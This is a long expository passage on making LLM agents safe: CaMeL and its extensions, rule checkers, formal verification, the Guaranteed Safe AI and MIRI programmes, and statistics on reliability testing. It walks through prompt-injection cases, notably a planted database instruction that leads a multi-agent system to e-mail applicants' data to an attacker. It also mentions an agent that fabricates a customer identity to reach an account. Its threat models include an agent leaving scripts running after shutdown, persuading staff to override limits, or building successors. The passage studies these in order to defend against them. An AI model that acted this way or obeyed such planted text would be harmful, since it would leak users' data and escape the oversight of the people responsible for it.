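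Suppose an attacker sends an e-mail in the courier's name, telling the assistant to post the whole customer list to an outside address. The e-mail may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong value for `number`. The plan has no line that reads the customer list, and nothing in the e-mail can add one.

An attacker can still do damage by changing the data. If the planner had taken the customer's address from the e-mail too, the attacker could have substituted another address, and the same four steps would have sent the message there. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their labels. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends the design, describes the policies that use these labels as Python functions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the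 relevant policy, which allows or refuses the call.

| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mail* | the courier | no | shop staff, courier |
| *number* | *mail*, through the quarantined model | no | shop staff, courier |
| *address* | the shop's customer records | yes | shop staff, that customer |

One sensible policy requires the recipient's address to come from the employee or the customer records. The plan above satisfies it, but the version that took the address from the e-mail does not. Another sensible policy allows information to be sent only to people who may read it. This policy blocks the harmless plan, because the tracking number comes from a message between the courier and the shop, and the customer isn't on that message's list of readers. The shop would have to write an exception for tracking numbers or ask the employee to confirm each message.

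### What CaMeL guarantees

The central guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan set by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of that plan the agent follows. If the plan includes "if the courier reports the parcel lost, refund the customer", a forged e-mail can trigger a refund. CaMeL also guarantees that no call goes ahead if a policy forbids it.

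These guarantees depend on a correct interpreter, correct labels and a trustworthy user. If an employee pastes a stranger's message into the request, the system treats that message as trusted. CaMeL also does not guarantee that the plan matches the request or that the tracking number is right.

The design has some mathematical support. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) left a machine-checked proof for future work and warned that secrets could leak through the time a program takes to run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small formal language and includes a theorem that changes to data labelled untrusted can't influence any value the system treats as trusted. To get credit for such a proof under aviation's DO-333, a developer would also have to show that the model represents the real interpreter.

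The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated e-mail, banking, Slack and travel accounts, and 35 goals for attackers. Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, report in the June 2025 revision of their paper that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Other researchers have measured larger losses of usefulness. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 17 others, both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it blocked the plan. They didn't test Haiku without CaMeL, so we can't tell how many of the remaining tasks were too hard for the model.

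Peters-Gill and colleagues did make that comparison, using five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen. CaMeL worked reasonably well only after the researchers added a full description of each tool's output format.

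### When one agent instructs another

A system of agents can lose control-flow integrity even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that used GPT-5.2: one read a database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator gave orders to both. The user asked the agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address.

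The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans, as CaMeL guarantees. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner read the planted instruction and added a line that e-mailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

These agents relied on an unstated assumption that instructions contain only trusted text, whereas the compositional proof about the two rescue robots stated its assumption that messages arrive. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any such hierarchy with two or more agents and one untrusted tool has this weakness for at least one request. Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

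The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in their multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Separate channels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, so the argument from the design is better evidence than the count. Because the researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, we can also learn little from the results about attacks that leave the plan alone and change an address or an amount.

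### Rules checked before each tool call

Developers can also leave the agent's design as it is and check each call against a list of rules. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) offer a small language for this. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. In their example, an agent has to ask its user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. A similar rule for refunds at the shop might look like this:

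```
rule @large_refund
trigger Refund
check over_50_pounds
      !approved_by_employee
enforce stop
end
```

AgentSpec also offers `user_inspection`, which prompts the user to confirm the action. Using it here would be a mistake because the user is the customer, who wants the refund and will confirm it. Another option, `llm_self_examine`, has a language model re-evaluate the action, so the safeguard again depends on learned behaviour.

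A programmer has to write the functions named in the `check` lines. To decide whether an employee has approved a refund, the program must keep track of earlier events, and it can use a small state machine to do this. The machine starts in the state "unverified", and later events can move it to other states.

| State | Customer's identity confirmed | Employee approves a refund | Agent requests £50 or less | Agent requests more than £50 |
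|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | go to Verified | no change | block | block |
| Verified | no change | go to Approved | pay | block and alert an employee |
| Approved | no change | replace the old approval | pay | pay if order and amount match, then go to Verified |

A tester can try all twelve combinations of state and event in an afternoon. Each large refund needs a new approval, because the machine returns to the "verified" state after paying. The shop's login system has to confirm the customer's identity, because otherwise the agent could pass this check just by writing that it had confirmed the identity.

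The machine still lets an agent exceed the refund limit by splitting a refund into smaller requests. For example, it will pay six requests for £50 on the same order, for a total of £300. It should apply the limit to the total refunded on the order.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, do household tasks or drive cars. It stopped over 90% of unsafe code from running, prevented all the hazardous household actions and kept the cars within traffic laws in every scenario tested, while adding only milliseconds of delay. These results show that AgentSpec works when somebody has written a suitable rule. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less complete. They caught 71% of the household hazards and prevented the cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

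A high blocking rate also means little on its own. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a checker is perfectly safe but useless if it refuses everything. It recommends measuring how many correct actions the checker lets through as well as how many bad ones.

Dantas and colleagues review two later systems that go beyond checking single calls. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its tool call, and steers the model towards a permitted call. ProbGuard learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation, and warns in advance. In simulated driving, its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds early without false alarms. Its forecasts depend on the runs it learned from, however, and a new attack may not resemble any of them.

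### Checking the whole plan before it starts

Checks on individual calls often catch problems late. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates security alerts and needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network. If the agent's plan has no step for getting approval, a call-by-call check catches this only at the last step, after a long investigation. Such checks also can't enforce rules that require a later action, such as closing every ticket the agent opens.

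Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the program written by CaMeL's planner before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite state machine and passes it to nuXmv, the model checker that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used for their cockpit assistant. It allows each loop to repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans but won't miss a violation that occurs only on a later pass. When a plan breaks a rule, nuXmv returns the sequence of steps that breaks it, and the planner uses that sequence to write a new plan.

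The method can check only what is known in advance. It reproduced 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that emerge during the run, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them at the time of the call.

In the security-alert scenario, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result demonstrates what CaMeLoT can do more than it compares the two systems. In another test, an impatient user tells the agent to skip the approval and disconnect the computer because a colleague was suspicious. CaMeL accepts the plan because it treats the user as trusted. CaMeLoT rejects it, so its rules protect the organisation from its own staff as well as from outsiders.

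But the approval rule in this experiment requires only that the agent has called the tool for requesting approval. A plan that sends the request and disconnects the computer without waiting for an answer satisfies the formula, unless the tool itself makes the plan wait. The deletion rule for the shop's database had the same weakness, because the protection it gave depended on which event counted as *approve*.

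Such checks can be quick. Dantas and colleagues cite AgentProof, which verifies agent workflows with up to 5,000 steps and branches in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 55% failed a rule about human approval. But AgentProof needs a fixed workflow and CaMeLoT needs a complete program. Many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no plan to check. In the studies reviewed, systems that verified agents' plans handled only 5 to 30 actions.

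### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps. In a study of household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

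In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), blocking 94% of unsafe actions in customer service left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The conclusions we can draw from this depend heavily on the study's design.

The researchers ran 2,970 simulated conversations in which an agent changed flight bookings or handled retail orders. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the basic version, every tool call ran immediately. In another version, a verifier with a copy of the company's policy checked each call first, and the agent could revise a rejected call up to three times. The verifier was the same small language model as the agent with a different prompt, not a coded rule like the refund machine above.

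| Model and task | Completed safely: no verifier | Completed safely: verifier with policy | Completed with a violation: no verifier | Completed with a violation: verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

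Safe completion was rare without the verifier, and adding the verifier never reduced it further. Dantas and colleagues list "enforcement reduces" safe success among their main claims, but their results don't support it. The clear drawback was extra computation, as the versions with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

The 94% figure applies to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. It is hard to reconcile with the table, where 97% of tasks completed in that setting still involved a violation. Evidently, either the verifier missed violations or the researchers' audit of the finished conversations counted things that the verifier didn't.

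Most violations in the retail tasks involved made-up identifiers. In one conversation, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this and gave it access to an account. This agent had no verifier and nothing had blocked it, although Dantas and colleagues present such inventions as a way around blocked actions. Sah and colleagues propose a coded check that rejects any identifier not retrieved by an earlier tool call. CaMeL's labels, which record where each value came from, serve much the same purpose.

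Agent-C's results suggest that enforcement need not reduce the number of finished tasks. Dantas and colleagues report that enforcement raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. Their tests also covered retail and airline work, but used a much stronger model and a system that proposes a permitted action instead of only refusing a forbidden one.

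All these numbers are provisional. Dantas and colleagues grade their evidence with GRADE, a scheme from medicine. They rate the evidence for seven of their nine principal claims, including those about enforcement, as "very low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They rate the evidence as "moderate" for the other two claims, which are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models usually write temporal logic with correct syntax.

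When the reviewers repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten relevant papers that the first search had missed. CaMeL isn't among the review's 38 studies either, but including it would hardly have changed the main conclusion, because CaMeL only restricts which calls the agent can make and with what data. An agent can respect those restrictions throughout a task and still do the wrong thing.

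### The permission layer as a partition

Aircraft makers face a related problem when programs of different software levels share a computer. They use partitioning, which gives each program its own memory and share of processor time, so that a fault in a Level C program can't disturb a Level A one. Under DO-178C, the software that separates the programs must meet the highest level of any program it protects. The seL4 kernel provides this kind of separation, and Simplex applies a similar idea to control.

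The permission layer of a language-model agent can serve the same purpose. The refund machine and CaMeL's interpreter are ordinary software, so engineers can write requirements for them, trace each requirement to code, measure test coverage and prove some of their properties, whichever model the agent uses. Engineers lose this advantage when the layer itself relies on a language model, as it does when one writes Progent's policies or acts as the verifier in Sah and colleagues' experiment. The published systems are research prototypes, and nobody has yet developed one to the standard set out in DO-178C.

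A well-built layer lets the shop limit its losses without knowing anything about the model. If the machine refunds at most £50 per order and £2,000 per day without an employee's approval, unapproved refunds can cost at most £2,000 a day, even if an attacker controls the model completely. The shop can decide whether it can afford that loss, much as an aircraft maker assesses the worst effect of a failure before assigning a software level.

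Partitioning works so well in aircraft partly because the less trusted program has no authority over the critical function. The software that runs the cabin screens never needs to raise the spoilers, but the refund agent has to issue refunds to do its job, and the permission layer can't distinguish a deserved refund of £40 from an undeserved one. The shop can at least cap the amount refunded. Limits offer less protection when an agent adjusts medication in a hospital. A rule might keep every dose between 5 and 20 milligrams, and a dose of 15 could still kill a patient who needed 5.

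## Designs that aim to prove a whole agent safe

To prove that an agent always chooses a dose that suits the patient, engineers would need a mathematical description of what the drug does in the body and a way to check the agent's choices against it. They would also need to know that the agent will keep choosing well in new situations, or after it has replaced parts of itself. Two research programmes have tried to develop the theory needed for such proofs about very capable agents. One began with the agent's reasoning and the other with a model of the world it acts on.

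### Understanding reasoning before building it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, called its programme "highly reliable agent designs". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls for theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers never imagined. Researchers would first describe ideal reasoning and decision-making, ignoring how much computation they would take. Engineers could then build systems whose success they could explain.

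Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of the institute, describes four research topics. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, says that his list is not exhaustive:

- Epistemology: how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices, or when copies of it face the same choice.
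- Logical uncertainty: how an agent should assign probabilities to facts that follow from what it already knows but would take too long to work out.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason reliably about similar agents, including ones with far more computing power, without simulating them.

### An agent that builds its successor

The last topic most clearly shows what a result would look like. Suppose a hospital's dosing agent, A, can write a faster version of itself, B. A takes an action only after proving it safe using a fixed set of axioms and rules, T. B would work the same way, with the same T. A must therefore prove that handing over to B is safe before it does so.

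A can't check B's future decisions one by one, because if it could work them all out in advance, it would have little reason to build B. It needs a general argument:

1. B takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action B takes is safe.

A can establish the first step by inspecting B's code, but it can't prove the second in general, even though that step looks obvious. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system like T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", it can already prove X. A can therefore prove the second step for a particular 10-milligram dose only if it can already prove that this dose is safe. It would have to check each of B's actions itself, which this approach was meant to avoid. If T could prove the second step for every statement, it could prove any statement,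 including 0 = 1.

One way around this is to give A stronger axioms than B. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and let T₃ add it about T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T. The chain ends after three replacements, and each successor can prove less than the agent it replaces.

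A full solution would be a rule that lets an agent prove it is safe to hand over to a successor with the same rule and equally strong axioms, with no limit on the number of successive handovers. Researchers have found only partial solutions. In 2016, the institute published an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and eventually treats its later estimates as more reliable than its current ones. This is roughly the kind of trust that A can't justify in B, but the algorithm is much too slow to be practical and isn't a design for an agent. Even a full solution would not establish which doses are safe, because T would still need axioms about the drug.

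### Dewey's reservations

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for the programme, but ended up with a simple one. The argument is that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes capable enough. Designers without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should understand reasoning first.

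Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, called this a decent summary but wanted to rephrase the part about minor mistakes. He had in mind choices like the C programming language's decision in the early 1970s to mark where a piece of text ends instead of storing its length. That decision still causes security holes. Soares did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe", and thought a serious design flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work. The institute therefore wanted a theory to guide engineers more than it wanted a certificate for a finished product.

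Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but doubted that better ones would apply to real systems. He found no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. The best-known attempt, AIXI, describes an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, but no computer can run it. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon was a better example of useful basic theory.

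Dewey also noted that few AI researchers supported the programme. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of the institute's papers, and their comments suggested that other technical work had more potential to reduce the risks. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He gave the institute's programme about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it matured and others did little other safety research, and about 10% once he accounted for that research. He still wanted to support some of the programme, partly because few others would.

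His doubts about applicability have held up. The most capable agents today use language models, which learn from human text and feedback. They don't choose actions by proving theorems in a fixed system, so a result about A and B wouldn't apply to them directly. But this doesn't show that the approach Dewey preferred can deliver high assurance, because training a model on human approval produces no proof of what it will do in a new situation.

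The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that too little time remained for this research to have much effect, and in 2024 the institute ended its work on agent foundations to focus on policy and public communication. Others continue the research. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes one such group, Dovetail, which uses mathematics to study the nature of AI agents.

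### Guaranteed Safe AI

The second programme allows the agent's reasoning to remain a mystery and asks for proof about its effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of designs with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
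- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the agent meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can find dangerous behaviour but can't guarantee that none remains. OpenAI's staff and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to present a safety case with numerical guarantees, although people disagree about how AI developers use safety cases in practice. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

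The verifier must approve the agent in advance or check each output before it takes effect. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. Developers can use an untrusted AI to search for proofs because the checker will reject any faulty ones.

A rule about the patient's health needs a world model because the same dose can help one patient and harm another. The £50 refund limit in the earlier example did not need one because it concerned only what the agent requested and what the program paid.

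### How a proof depends on the world model

Suppose the dosing agent controls a pump that gives a patient up to 10 mg of a drug every hour, and the specification limits the amount in the body to 40 mg. According to the world model, the body removes 30% of the drug each hour. If the agent always gives the maximum, the amount in the body is 10 mg after the first dose, 17 mg after the second and 21.9 mg after the third. It approaches 10 ÷ 0.3 = 33.3 mg but never reaches it. A verifier can therefore certify any agent that uses this pump, even if nobody understands the agent's neural network.

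If the patient has weak kidneys and removes only 20% of the drug each hour, the amount approaches 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 mg and passes 40 mg at the eighth dose. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this patient. A more cautious model can include such patients, but it has a drawback.

| World model | Upper limit with 10 mg every hour | What the verifier can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient removes 30% per hour | 33.3 mg | Doses of 10 mg are safe |
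| Every patient removes between 20% and 40% per hour | 50 mg | Only doses up to 8 mg are safe |
| The same, except for at most 1% of patients | none for the exceptions | With 8 mg doses, a randomly chosen patient has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 40 mg |

With 8 mg doses, a patient who removes 40% of the drug an hour never has more than 20 mg of it in the body, which may be too little to work. All three models also leave out other medicines. If a second drug stops the kidneys from removing the first, none of the guarantees holds for that patient, and rechecking the proofs wouldn't reveal the problem.

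Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent proved safe for *n* steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000 per hour, this lower bound is 97.6% for one day of treatment, but only 48.7% for 30 days. Raising it to 99.9% for 30 days would require an ε of about 1.4 in a million per hour. The true probability of safety may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. The proof doesn't establish ε, so the hospital needs an estimate based on drug trials and patient records.

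### Levels of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on a separate scale, based on how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 4 on one scale isn't equivalent to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
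| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
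| 5 | No model: the rule must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | The same, searching likely failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a limited time |
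| 9 | | | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 strong enough for high assurance. The proof about the pump would reach level 10, because it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Its specification is at level 3, and so is its world model if experts have audited it. A high level in one column doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 10 proof based on a level 1 simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

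### People and biology

The most obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate model of a patient, let alone of society. Among Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, translating computer code requires a model of only the program's inputs and what an attacker can do, but a "climate agent" that would design ways to stabilise the climate needs a model of the Earth's climate and ecosystems. They accept that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour would itself be a form of general AI. They also accept that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

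One reply is that a model can list a range of things a person might do, without predicting exactly which they will do, and the agent must be safe in every case. This works well if the range is small. If the dosing model allows a nurse to give any number of extra doses at any time, the verifier can't certify any dose at all. If it allows only one extra dose a day, the hospital needs evidence that nurses never give more than one.

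They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an agent needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a safety proof must cover everything that could happen. The agent's knowledge may also be spread across its weights in a form that no one can audit. An agent can also do harm without an accurate model, for example by causing an overdose without understanding the body.

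Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An outside expert could check whether the dosing model accounts for weak kidneys or other medicines. That makes the method easier to criticise, but the assumptions still need evidence.

An agent could learn the model from data instead. In one approach, associated with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the system considers many theories and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. Bengio and colleagues used this approach to derive a limit on the probability of harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this guarantee fails completely unless one of the theories is correct. For example, if every theory assumes that the patient takes no other medicines, more data will improve the estimate of how fast the body removes a drug but won't correct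 the assumption. The essay also argues that, for an agent that works in many different settings, checking that the theories include the right one amounts to the original safety problem.

### Hardware and the meaning of harm

Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. For example, in some memory chips, a program that rapidly rereads one row of memory can change the contents of a neighbouring row, even without permission to write there.

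Dalrymple and colleagues refer to a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of their co-authors, to start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof based on physics that it meets its specification. Engineers would then combine these into larger systems. The devices would have to reveal any failure or tampering. This seems feasible for some simple devices, but a proof about a chip's design doesn't show that the factory followed the design, so someone still has to inspect and measure the chips.

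Specifying harm may be harder still. The 40 mg limit stands in for "don't harm the patient", but an agent can obey it and still do harm. If its developers reward it for relieving pain, it might keep a patient just below the limit for weeks and damage the liver. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Another option is to forbid the agent from doing anything it "believes" to be harmful. Engineers can look up a BDI agent's beliefs in its database, but they have no reliable way to find a neural network's beliefs in its weights.

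Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can often define safety for a whole system even when they can't define it for each part. For example, a car maker can require that a car must not hit anyone, even if it doesn't specify what a pedestrian looks like. This works for collisions, but harmful advice has no equally clear definition. They also say that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, which is fair but doesn't make a guarantee any easier to obtain. Their suggestion that AI systems could propose and criticise specifications is promising, although language models can also write well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, as the experiments with temporal logic showed.

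### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been putting some of these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first led. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

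The plan has changed considerably. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it changed because AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to open-source tools that help AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) had explained that the programme needed to have an effect sooner because AI might change society sooner than expected, and that work on information technology produces feedback much faster.

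ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight new projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Much of this research aims to prove properties of what AI agents make, such as software, rather than of the agents themselves. This is much easier because a program has a precise meaning, and its world model can be a short list of permitted inputs and attacks. Ammann's main precedent is DARPA's HACMS programme, in which hackers failed to break out of an isolated part of a vehicle's computer. She notes that proofs have historically required much more work as systems grow, though AI might change that.

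ARIA is still pursuing work on physical systems. Ammann wants to certify combinations of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller for uses such as energy and medical devices. She expects that once AI systems write most of the proofs, people will need to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds tools for finding hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

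### Where the system ends

Safety-critical engineers usually prove something much narrower than the safety of a whole system. The maker of an infusion pump might prove that its software never delivers more than the rate entered on the control panel. A doctor chooses that rate, and the hospital relies on other evidence, such as the doctor's training, that the choice is sound. Similarly, aviation's DO-333 gives credit for proofs that software meets particular requirements, and the aircraft maker needs other evidence for the sensors, the wings and the crew. For the pump, a Guaranteed Safe AI proof would also cover the doctor's choice and the patient's response.

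To prove a whole agent safe, engineers must decide where the system ends. For an infusion pump, they can draw the boundary at the control panel and the needle. The decision is much harder for an agent that can write programs and talk to staff. The agent might leave behind a script that keeps changing doses after someone has switched the agent off, persuade a nurse to override a limit, or build a successor. If engineers leave these possibilities out, their hazard analysis will miss ways the agent could cause harm, but including them requires a model of the nurse and a way to reason about a successor more capable than the agent itself.

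A control diagram separates the controller from the thing it controls, but an agent that can change its own program is both. Engineers have no accepted theory of how to draw the boundary in that case, which is one of the questions the institute's researchers were trying to answer.

Designers can avoid much of the difficulty of proving a whole agent safe by proving narrow properties of devices that the agent can't change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several early applications, including computers that no one can log into without the right credentials, AI chips with a remote off switch, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A manufacturer could realistically prove that its synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list. Biologists would still have to choose the sequences, and the list would omit any pathogen that nobody has recognised as dangerous.

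## How much testing and operating experience can show

When engineers can't prove something about an agent, they have to judge it from how the agent performs in tests or in service. How much testing or operating experience they need depends mainly on how rare failures are supposed to be, and they can calculate it with a short formula.

### The length of a test without failures

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. In a very short interval of *d* hours, it survives with probability 1 − λ*d*. A test of *t* hours contains *t*/*d* such intervals, so the system passes with probability (1 − λ*d*)^(*t*/*d*). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*).

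A system with an unacceptable failure rate should have little chance of passing. If testers want confidence C, they make the test long enough that such a system would pass with probability at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−λ*t*) equal to 1 − C and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

The numerator is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. The formula also works for tasks if λ is the failure rate per task.

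| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Test needed, without any failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 agent tasks | 95% | about 30,000 tasks |
| 1 in 10,000 demands on a shutdown system | 99% | about 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 99% | about 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 99% | about 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

The last row uses the rate that aviation allows for a catastrophic failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,500 years to accumulate the required hours.

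A pass at 95% confidence means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of completing all 30,000 tasks without a failure. The probability that the tested agent has a lower failure rate than that also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

A single failure during the test raises the number of tasks required to about 47,000. If the developers fix the fault, they have a new agent and must start counting again. Testers also have to recognise failures, and if they notice only half of them, they need 60,000 tasks to reach the original target.

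### From single steps to whole tasks

If each step of an agent's task succeeds 99.9% of the time and the steps fail independently, the agent has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 steps without an error. To complete 99% of 1,000-step tasks, it would have to average no more than about one error per 100,000 steps.

Multiplying the success rates of an agent's steps can give the wrong success rate for whole tasks if errors depend on one another. Suppose each task has 1,000 steps. An agent might misread one task in 1,000 and get every step of it wrong, but make no mistakes in the others. It then gets 99.9% of steps right and completes 99.9% of its tasks. If it instead makes exactly one error in every task, it still gets 99.9% of steps right but completes no task without error. Multiplication also ignores errors that the agent notices and corrects. Testers therefore learn more by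 counting successful tasks.

Dependence between tests can also make them less informative than their number suggests. If testers generate 30,000 tasks from 100 templates, and the agent treats all tasks from one template alike, they have in effect run only 100 tests. Passing them all rules out only failure rates of 3% or more, which is 300 times the intended limit of 1 in 10,000.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

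Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, and why the obvious shortcuts don't help. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, first argue that software has a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A fault causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive, and because the inputs vary at random, the failures also occur at random.

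A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

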